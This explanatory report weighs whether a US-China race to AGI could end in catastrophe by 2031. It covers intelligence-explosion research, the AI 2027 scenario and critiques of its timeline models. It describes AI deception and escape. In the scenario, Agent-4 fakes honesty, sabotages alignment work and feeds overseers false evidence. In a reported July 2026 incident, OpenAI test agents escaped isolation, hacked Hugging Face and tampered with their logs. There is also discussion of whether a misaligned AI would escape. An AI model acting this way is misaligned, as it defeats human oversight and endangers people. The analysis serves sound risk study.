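# Whether a race to AGI between the United States and China could end in catastrophe by 2031, and the forecasts behind the warnings

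## The claim and the steps it depends on

The United States and China are the two main centres of advanced work on artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians and company heads often describe the contest between them as a race, in which each side speeds up because it expects the other to gain by arriving first. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. There is no agreed test for AGI, and forecasters define it differently. Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". The term has recently become ambiguous because President Donald Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the progressive news site Common Dreams points out.

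The warning is that the US-China race to AGI could end in catastrophe by the end of 2031. Catastrophe means human extinction, permanent loss of human control over the future, or a great-power war set off by AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post. Coxon also wrote that he did not feel the world was on track to prevent a global race, in a passage reprinted by NDTV. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. In China, Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has written that the danger of human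 extinction is growing by the day, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read. Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleases only China.

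These statements don't all make the same claim. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and his figure covers extinction from AI whether or not China has anything to do with it. Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believe. Axios took the researchers seriously and still called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", while critics suspect the companies of talking up their products to raise valuations and invite rules that suit them. The warning is easier to appraise as four separate steps:

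1. AGI, or AI that automates AI research, arrives by the end of 2031.
2. The United States and China are then in a close race.
3. The race makes developers spend less time and effort on safety than they otherwise would.
4. That shortfall leads to catastrophe by the end of 2031.

Someone who denies any one of these can reject the warning while accepting the other three. Most published forecasts concern only the first.

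### AI that does AI research

Step 1 includes automated AI research because it could bring AGI, and then superintelligence, quickly. Takeoff is the period in which AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. The paper uses the term "intelligence explosion" for a loop fast enough to squeeze years of progress into months or less. Its co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

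The loop depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which Anthropic calls "the most important ingredient" for frontier models. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert-level research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's current compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

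More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because each advance tends to take more labour than the last. Economists describe this balance with a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and accelerates above 1. In the last case, each round of improvement adds labour faster than the problems get harder, and progress keeps accelerating for as long as that lasts. Chan and colleagues rely on central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, they calculate that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

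Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if useful experiments need more compute as models grow, a shortage of compute could stop the explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Large training runs can take three months or more, no matter how capable the system planning them is. Some tasks may also remain hard to automate for years, and nobody has good data on which ones.

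People also disagree about how far automation has already gone. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, answers with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's systems finish with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Naam's objection is about speed, so a reader could accept the whole account of takeoff and still doubt that it starts by 2031.

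### The race and its cost in safety

A race is close when the front-runner is only a short time ahead. This lead is usually given in months, but a single number leaves out a lot. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is said to be in, how large it is and how long it would last. Others doubt that there is a race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a guest on The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, finds it hard to use the word when the two countries want such different things from AI. Alvin Wang Graylin goes further in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, dismissing as "complete BS" the idea that America must run as fast as possible because China won't slow down.

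Even if they are right, the danger may remain, because developers respond to what they believe about a rival. *A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 essay in Harvard International Review, describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles and built up their own forces in response. The United States was actually ahead. A country sprinting against an imagined competitor could abandon just as much caution as one in a real race. The belief in a race is evident in Washington. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that rushing AI rules into law would mean losing the race to China. Beijing regards calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance, according to Leia Wang, a Carnegie Endowment scholar interviewed by CBS News.

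A hurried developer would mainly skimp on testing, security and alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Alignment is difficult because developers train a system on examples and can't directly see what it has learned. Harvard International Review describes a machine trained to pick strawberries that has actually learned to pick the nearest red object. Nobody notices the error until the machine encounters a red pepper. Finding such errors takes time, which developers could lose in a race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

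Step 3 is harder to establish than it looks, though, because it requires companies to neglect safety more than they would without the contest between the two countries. Much of the testimony from insiders concerns competition among American companies. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly, and Amodei blames commercial incentives for the race to the bottom he fears. If OpenAI and Anthropic would rush each other just as hard without Chinese AI, the rivalry with China doesn't increase their neglect of safety.

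Rivalry between the two countries might add to the shortfall in two ways. Fear of China can block rules that would have slowed every American company at once, as Johnson's remark illustrates, and each government can push its own developers to deploy quickly. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes companies that can't slow down alone and two governments whose fear of each other makes matters worse. Neither argument shows how large the extra shortfall is, and its size matters for everything that follows.

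### Three routes from haste to catastrophe

The route to catastrophe that Coxon and Hubinger have in mind is loss of control, in which AI systems come to pursue aims their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Chan and colleagues argue that automated research makes this more likely, because people who no longer do the research lose both the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then corrupt the training of its successors or escape the environment where its developers keep it.

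The latter has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents through cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

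That would be a disaster, but people would still be in charge of the world afterwards. Extinction or permanent loss of control would require much more capable systems. Hubinger agrees. He considers the risk from present models low and fears the superintelligence that a takeoff could produce. Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the later stages might go slowly or well. AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people time to respond. AI may also speed up safety research.

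The United States and China could go to war even without a misaligned AI. A state that went through takeoff first might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to strike, or threaten to, while it still could. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt made a version of this argument in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of AI. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), they expect any state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence to provoke sabotage, including attacks on data centres.

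This route depends less than the others on step 3, since a rival might attack a careful front-runner as readily as a reckless one. Haste contributes by giving governments less time to agree on limits and by tempting armed forces to rely on inadequately tested systems. However, Chan and colleagues note that capabilities may spread quickly enough to prevent either side from gaining a large lead, and that advances that favour defenders could make relations more stable.

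The last route is misuse, in which people use AI to do deliberate harm. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A company in a hurry may secure that file badly, or release a model before its safeguards work. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that one motivated person with AI assistance could do what used to take teams of experts. Biology is the usual example because an attack can spread faster than the defence against it. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

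Most misuse, however terrible, would not be a catastrophe as this report uses the word. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible. An engineered pandemic on that scale would meet their definition, but it would count here only if it went on to cause extinction, a permanent loss of control, or a great-power war.

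### Multiplying the steps

The warning comes true only if all four steps hold, so its probability is the product of the four steps' probabilities. The figures below are illustrative, not actual forecasts, and show how three people might judge the same evidence differently.

| Step | Worried reader | Middling reader | Doubtful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI or automated AI research by the end of 2031 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
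| 2. Close race between the two countries | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3. Race reduces safety effort | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4. Shortfall leads to catastrophe by the end of 2031 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| All four | about 35% | about 5% | about 0.2% |

The worried and the doubtful reader differ by no more than a factor of six on any single step, but their conclusions differ by a factor of about 150. The doubtful reader still gives AGI by 2031 a 15% chance, which many people would have considered high not long ago. Even the worried reader thinks that at least one step in this particular chain probably won't happen.

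In this example, most of the disagreement comes from the first and last steps, which concern when AGI arrives and whether a shortfall in safety is fatal. If the worried and the doubtful reader agreed on the numbers for steps 2 and 3, which concern China and safety effort, their estimates would still differ by a factor of 32.

The probabilities can be multiplied only if each is conditional on the steps before it. The worried reader's 0.6 is the chance of catastrophe given that AGI has arrived, the race is close and safety has suffered. Multiplying four unconditional forecasts from different sources would be a mistake, because the steps affect one another. Timing is the clearest example. In AI 2027, a scenario of a race that ends in disaster, the intelligence explosion comes in 2027, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early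 as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Someone who expects AGI in 2031 leaves almost no time for such a delay before the end of that year, and so should give step 4 a much lower probability than someone who expects AGI in 2027, even if they agree on how dangerous AGI is.

The product also leaves out other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it is lower than the total risk. A company with no serious competitor could lose control of its own system, and so could a country that wrongly believed its rival was racing. The middling reader gives the whole chain a 5% chance. If catastrophe by 2031 had a 2% chance in the other 95% of cases (again an invented figure), the total would be about 7%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is also a total, and it covers a longer period, so it isn't comparable to the 5%.

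## The AI 2027 scenario, in which the race ends in disaster

All four steps happen in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival, almost month by month, until an AI wipes out humanity in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work and wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

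The title has caused some confusion. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but the most likely year can still have much less than a 50% chance. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. Lifland gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and his own as about 2031 in Daniel Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, some months after it was recorded.

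### How China comes within two months

The fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on building AI that helps with AI research. AI 2027 expresses this help as a multiplier. At 1.5x, a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better methods of turning compute into performance. These account for about half of normal progress. AI doesn't speed up the growth of compute in 2027, so when algorithmic research runs at 10x, overall progress runs at only about 5x.

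| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Speed of algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps engineers write code | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 designs and runs experiments almost as well as top human engineers | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4x |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10x |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses the best humans at every part of AI research | 25x |
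| September 2027 | Agent-4 replaces Agent-3 | 50x |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000x |

At first, OpenBrain's research speeds up much less than its labour grows. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Research goes only four times faster because someone still has to choose good experiments and find the compute to run them. OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 to choose experiments better, and research speeds up further. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year of algorithmic progress every week.

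In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the leading American company. The Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research into one effort under DeepCent and sends most new chips to a single site. In February 2027, China steals the American model Agent-2. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

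By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. Its research runs at 10x, the speed OpenBrain reached in June, but OpenBrain is now at 25x. DeepCent has half as much compute as OpenBrain and can't expect to catch up on its own. The White House tightens its restrictions on chip sales and asks the Pentagon for contingency plans to strike Chinese data centres. China sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

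### The decision to continue or slow down

In September 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Agent-4's training mainly rewarded success at difficult tasks. It also rewarded honesty, but OpenBrain could check this only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 learned to appear honest in the rest. The researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment work when they add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging that work. Tools that monitor its internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover.

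The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Someone leaks their memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 when the evidence against it is alarming but circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

If DeepCent follows the path OpenBrain took, the committee can halt OpenBrain's work for up to two months before DeepCent draws level. During a one-month halt, DeepCent, moving at 10x, makes ten months' worth of progress at the human pace. That puts it where OpenBrain was a month before the halt began, so about half of OpenBrain's lead is left. OpenBrain gives up much more progress than China gains. A one-month halt forgoes 25 months of algorithmic progress at 25x, and more than four years at September's 50x. How useful the halt is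 depends on how long it takes to fix Agent-4.

The AI Futures Project wrote two endings to the scenario, each beginning with a 6–4 committee vote. In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 gives the committee false evidence that all is well and gains more autonomy. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader, afraid of both American power and misaligned AI, offers major concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that they should not stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

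December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control, though few realise it. The economy booms, and officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons. China's AI persuades Beijing of the same about America, and both countries hand over special zones to AI-run robot factories. Under a peace deal in 2029, an AI called Consensus-1 replaces the two national systems. People believe it will look after everyone, but the two misaligned AIs have designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030, once robots can run the economy without people, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

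In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies about their earlier work and catch them in contradictory lies, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20x, compared with 70x for Agent-4. By December, DeepCent has caught up.

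OpenBrain then regains the lead because the president has given it most of the compute of five American competitors, so it has five times as much compute as DeepCent. It trains an aligned model in January 2028 and has an aligned superintelligence a few months later. DeepCent, which felt unable to slow down, has settled for an alignment method that only seemed to work. In the AI Futures Project's summary of this ending, the United States makes a deal with China's weaker, misaligned AI by offering it resources in deep space. A small committee of executives and officials has power over humanity's future and uses it fairly well.

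OpenBrain can therefore use up its whole lead in time and still win, because it keeps its advantage in compute. It also needs luck, since it has to solve alignment within a few months. Lifland told Filan that the authors tried to write a good ending in which alignment took longer, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. They don't recommend either ending as a plan, and later published their own proposals as "AI 2040: Plan A".

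Self-interest, as well as fear of China, pushes the committee towards racing. The AI Futures Project points out that the executives and defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down. They might have found a reason to continue even if DeepCent had been two years behind.

### How the scenario compares with events

*AI 2027* gives dates and numbers for many of its predictions so that people can check them later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, changes that take 13 weeks in the scenario take 20 in reality. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including the arrival of impressive but unreliable AI agents.

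The 65% is an average of very different results. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The estimated speed-up of AI research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the authors had since decided that they overestimated it at the start. A simple mean of the individual predictions gives 75%, but almost half of those predictions concern compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category.

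In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It also changed which predictions it graded, dropping the compute predictions for late 2025 and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had included the disappointing SWE-bench result. The higher estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress accelerated.

The AI Futures Project calculates that an automated coder will arrive in mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. This is a less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder that OpenBrain builds in March 2027, so these dates don't mean that reality is only a few months behind the scenario.

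Stretching the rest of the race ending in the same way, from April 2025 at a 75% pace, moves superintelligence from December 2027 to late 2028 and human extinction from mid-2030 to early 2032. Extinction would then come just after the 2031 deadline, but permanent loss of control, which is also a catastrophe, would come about three years before it. These dates are rough because a constant pace is a strong assumption. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in compute and research staff to slow. In February, using the 65% pace, they allowed for this slowdown and moved their takeoff period from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

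The predictions about China had mixed results. The AI Futures Project considers the six-month gap "basically right", citing an index of AI capabilities that puts it at about seven months. It also still thinks 12% is a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute. But "China Wakes Up", in which Beijing merges its AI projects and makes acquiring compute a top priority, hasn't happened. The authors say they aren't China experts, but they think they would probably have heard if it had.

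This missed forecast affects the later plot, in which OpenBrain's lead is down to two months in August 2027 because China has both mobilised and stolen a model. Without those events, a company with the same evidence against its AI might have six months or more to investigate, and its leaders would find it harder to argue that stopping was too risky. China could still catch up in another way, such as through its own breakthrough.

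### Objections to the plot

OpenBrain's dominance at home is one of the least realistic parts of the story. In the scenario, its American competitors start three to nine months behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the real gap between the top American companies at the end of 2025 was no more than two months. Lifland told Filan that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when work on the scenario began in early 2024. By the time a closer race looked likely, changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting everything that followed. He now thinks the authors could have foreseen the closer race.

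He isn't sure whether more competitors would make the outcome better or worse. Companies that distrust one another might race harder, but several strong companies could also restrain one another, and the public would probably see new capabilities sooner. The AI Futures Project has since published a scenario with a closer contest, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain enters 2027 with two American rivals one month behind.

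If OpenBrain stopped for two months, its American rivals would overtake it before DeepCent caught up, so domestic competition alone would give it enough reason to continue. Fear of DeepCent would mainly be an argument against ordering all three American companies to stop.

Filan also asked why Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain instead of escaping, as people often expect a misaligned AI to do. Lifland answered that the leading companies own most of the world's advanced chips, so an escaped AI would have little compute. It might also get caught, while an AI that stayed could gain influence over the company and then the government. He accepts that escape could make sense for an AI that doubted it could align its successor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents far weaker than Agent-4 got out of their test environment.

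It may also seem too convenient that human researchers fail to align Agent-4, while Agent-4 aligns Agent-5 at the first attempt. Lifland agreed that if the problem is hard for people, it is probably hard for AI too. But he guessed that Agent-4 could put at least a thousand times as much high-quality thought into it, and suggested that an AI might find it easier to pass on its existing goals than people would to instil new ones. The argument about the amount of thought is stronger, but it depends on how capable the scenario assumes Agent-4 has become.

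The assumption that Agent-4 is misaligned in the first place has much less support. AI 2027 draws on quantitative forecasts of compute and takeoff speed but has nothing comparable for alignment. Lifland told Filan that misalignment was the typical view on the team when they started, and that he is "generally confused" about how likely alignment is to go well. He recalled giving the particular goals they chose for Agent-4 a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

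Much also depends on the technical guess that from 2027 OpenBrain's models will do part of their reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read, which the authors call "neuralese". When they wrote the scenario, they knew of no leading company that used this technique in its best models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if the AIs that first automate research still reason mostly in English that accurately reflects their thinking, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be considerably more hopeful. That would reduce the probability of step 4 without changing the date of AGI.

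Lifland told Filan that even if a misaligned AI took control, he puts the chance that it would kill everyone below 50%. Keeping people alive would take very few of its resources, and it might care about them slightly or have some other use for them. He also said that he and his co-authors hadn't thought much about why the AI waits until 2030 to use the bioweapon. In their view people had already lost by the end of 2027, so the bioweapon matters more to the scenario's drama than to its argument.

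Other critics focused on the dates. Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal found faults in the forecasting model that accompanied the scenario, and Lifland accepted several of their criticisms. The original model overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it had fully automated coding, and correcting this moved the expected dates later. Lifland rejected titotal's broader view that forecasts of this sort have little value.

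### What a scenario can say about probability

The exact sequence of events in AI 2027 is very unlikely, because a theft, a leaked memo, a particular kind of misalignment, a close committee vote and dozens of smaller events all have to happen. Any account of the next five years in this much detail would be just as unlikely, so this isn't a good reason to dismiss the scenario. The warning depends on the combined probability of all the futures that end the same way, including those with no theft and no committee, which AI 2027 doesn't calculate.

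Choosing the most likely event at each point doesn't solve the problem either. Lifland gave Filan the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who followed that rule would always leave it out, because in any given month it probably won't happen. Over two years, however, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The authors tried to include a realistic number of surprises, and Lifland thinks they probably included too few. Because the scenario includes surprises, a critic can pick out any one of them and correctly call it improbable.

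The two endings don't show how likely each outcome is, and the 6–4 vote in each doesn't mean they are about equally likely. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. It wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely have to happen, from the same starting point, for people to stay in control.

Writing a scenario helps show whether the steps of an argument fit together, because the writer has to say who has the chips, what the president knows and why nobody turns the AI off. Readers can then object to a specific claim. The AI 2027 team failed to write a realistic ending with a long slowdown, which is weak evidence that the steps of such an ending don't fit together, since other writers might manage it. Stories also persuade for reasons unrelated to evidence. Lifland said that one attraction of the format was that a scenario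 feels more real to readers than an abstract argument, but a wrong scenario would have the same effect.

The grades provide real evidence, but only about the part of the scenario that events have reached. The AI Futures Project based its predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends and considers them much better grounded than its later ones. It thought the climb through 2027, from AI that does most of an engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything, could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than the scenario depicts. A good record so far is a reason to take its dates for automated research more seriously, but it is very little evidence of whether an AI like Agent-4 would turn against its developers, or whether a committee would let it continue. The race and slowdown endings share every prediction graded so far, so the grades can't be evidence for one over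 the other.

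## The model that dates automated AI research

The dates in AI 2027 came partly from a simulation that estimates when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project has since replaced that model and revised the replacement several times. The results moved from 2027 or 2028 to the early 2030s, and by November 2026 the team was again forecasting 2027. These forecasts are among the most detailed arguments for step 1, so it matters how much they changed because of new evidence about AI and how much because of new modeling choices.

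### The April 2025 model and its curves

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and gives the same tasks to AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, such as 80%. By early 2025, METR had found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months since 2024, though it had few data points for the recent period.

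The AI Futures Project extended this trend to the horizon it thought a superhuman coder would need. The simulation started at a horizon of 15 minutes, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland set the required horizon at 10 years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. They gave about a 40% chance that growth would be exponential, with every doubling taking equally long, and about a 40% chance that it would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

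If a working year is 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's requirement is about 10 doublings away from 15 minutes and Lifland's is about 16. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that takes nearly four years for Jurkovic and six for Lifland. On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, which shortens the totals to about two and a half years for Jurkovic and three for Lifland. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so a requirement of a trillion years would be met in less time than that. All these times are shorter in the simulation, which includes the assumption that AI will speed up AI research along the way.

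The computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected specifically to this curve. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With so little data, choosing between them requires other arguments.

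The AI Futures Project had two such arguments. The first was that moving from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than moving from one day to two. The second was that if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon is in effect infinite, which a steady exponential never reaches. Another physicist disputed the second argument in the comments on a later AI Futures Project post, noting that an AI that can do 200-year tasks is already superhuman even though its horizon is finite. Kokotajlo answered that AI starts ahead of people on very short tasks, but people gain more from extra time and eventually overtake it. Once AI gains as much from extra time as people do, people never catch up at any length. He agreed, though, that a steady exponential with a lower required horizon was also a reasonable view.

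titotal found problems in the rest of the model too. Run backwards, its formula for AI's contribution implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The authors' preferred method began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, and later added estimates for the remaining gaps to real work. Their write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the code contained no such calculation, only date ranges the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed those ranges.

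Lifland checked the critique for errors before it came out and agreed to change parts of the write-up. He didn't accept that a forecast should leave out whatever lacks good data, since AI's effect on AI research would be one of the first things left out. That is a fair defence of having such a model, but a weaker one of its dates, because the authors' intuitions determined the answer where there was no data.

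### Why the next model was five years slower

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a model with an automated coder as its first milestone. The model tracks effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional compute. It projects how quickly a leading company's compute and research staff will grow, estimates how much progress they will make, and adds AI's contribution as AI automates more of the coding. It also allows for diminishing returns and a shortage of compute for experiments. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions give different dates, so the output is a probability distribution.

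The next skill in the model after coding is "research taste", which means choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. AI that matches the best human researchers at both skills can automate AI research completely. The AI Futures Project calls such an AI a Superhuman AI Researcher. An automated coder could arrive some time earlier.

With Lifland's median assumptions, the superexponential version of the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031. About two of the five years came from lowering the estimate of AI's effect on research before coding is fully automated. The old model didn't properly account for software advances getting harder, and it overestimated the effect of partly automated coding, in part because of a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did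 the limit on experiments. Changes to other estimates, mostly about time horizons, added the last year.

Only about 0.6 of those five years came from AI progress being slower than the authors had expected. The rest came from correcting mistakes and rethinking assumptions. The authors deserve credit for making these changes, but the changes also mean that the forecast could move by years without much happening in the world, and that it could still contain other mistakes.

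Their personal forecasts moved less than the model did, because they had never simply adopted its output. When an earlier version gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, Lifland's median was 2030, since he expected the model to have flaws he hadn't found. Several newspapers covered the new model as a delay to the apocalypse, and the AI Futures Project says in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they made substantial errors. Lifland's median alone doesn't show how uncertain he is. In December he gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

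### How much time horizons can show

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New evidence played a larger part this time. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR had improved its measurements and the latest models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time he used from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Coding tools were also selling fast, and Anthropic's Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

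Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which would take about six months at a steady four months each. In December Lifland, looking at the same graph, had put the requirement at about 125 years, seven doublings longer than Kokotajlo's new one.

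Kokotajlo had listed other doubts in December. Switching from a superexponential curve to a steady exponential, with no other changes, delayed the predicted arrival of his automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential gave 2030. METR also seemed to have used more skilled people to time the longer tasks, and its statistical method could occasionally shorten a model's horizon when the model did better on some tasks. He didn't think these last two problems mattered much.

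He was more worried that METR would become unable to measure horizons at all, because building longer tasks and paying people to do them gets exponentially more expensive. The best models have now reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Forecasters most need measurements at long horizons, where a steady trend differs most from one about to shoot upwards.

Naam has a different complaint about METR's tasks. A benchmark needs tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, so it tends to leave out the vague, messy work that takes up much of a researcher's day. He credits METR with knowing this and trying to fix it. If he is right, horizons would exaggerate what AI can do at work even if METR measured them perfectly. A constant exaggeration would only delay the forecast, but the widening gap he reports would make the trend itself misleading.

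### Working through the coding uplift model

By August the AI Futures Project preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses it in a simple model with three inputs: current uplift, its growth rate, and the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder.

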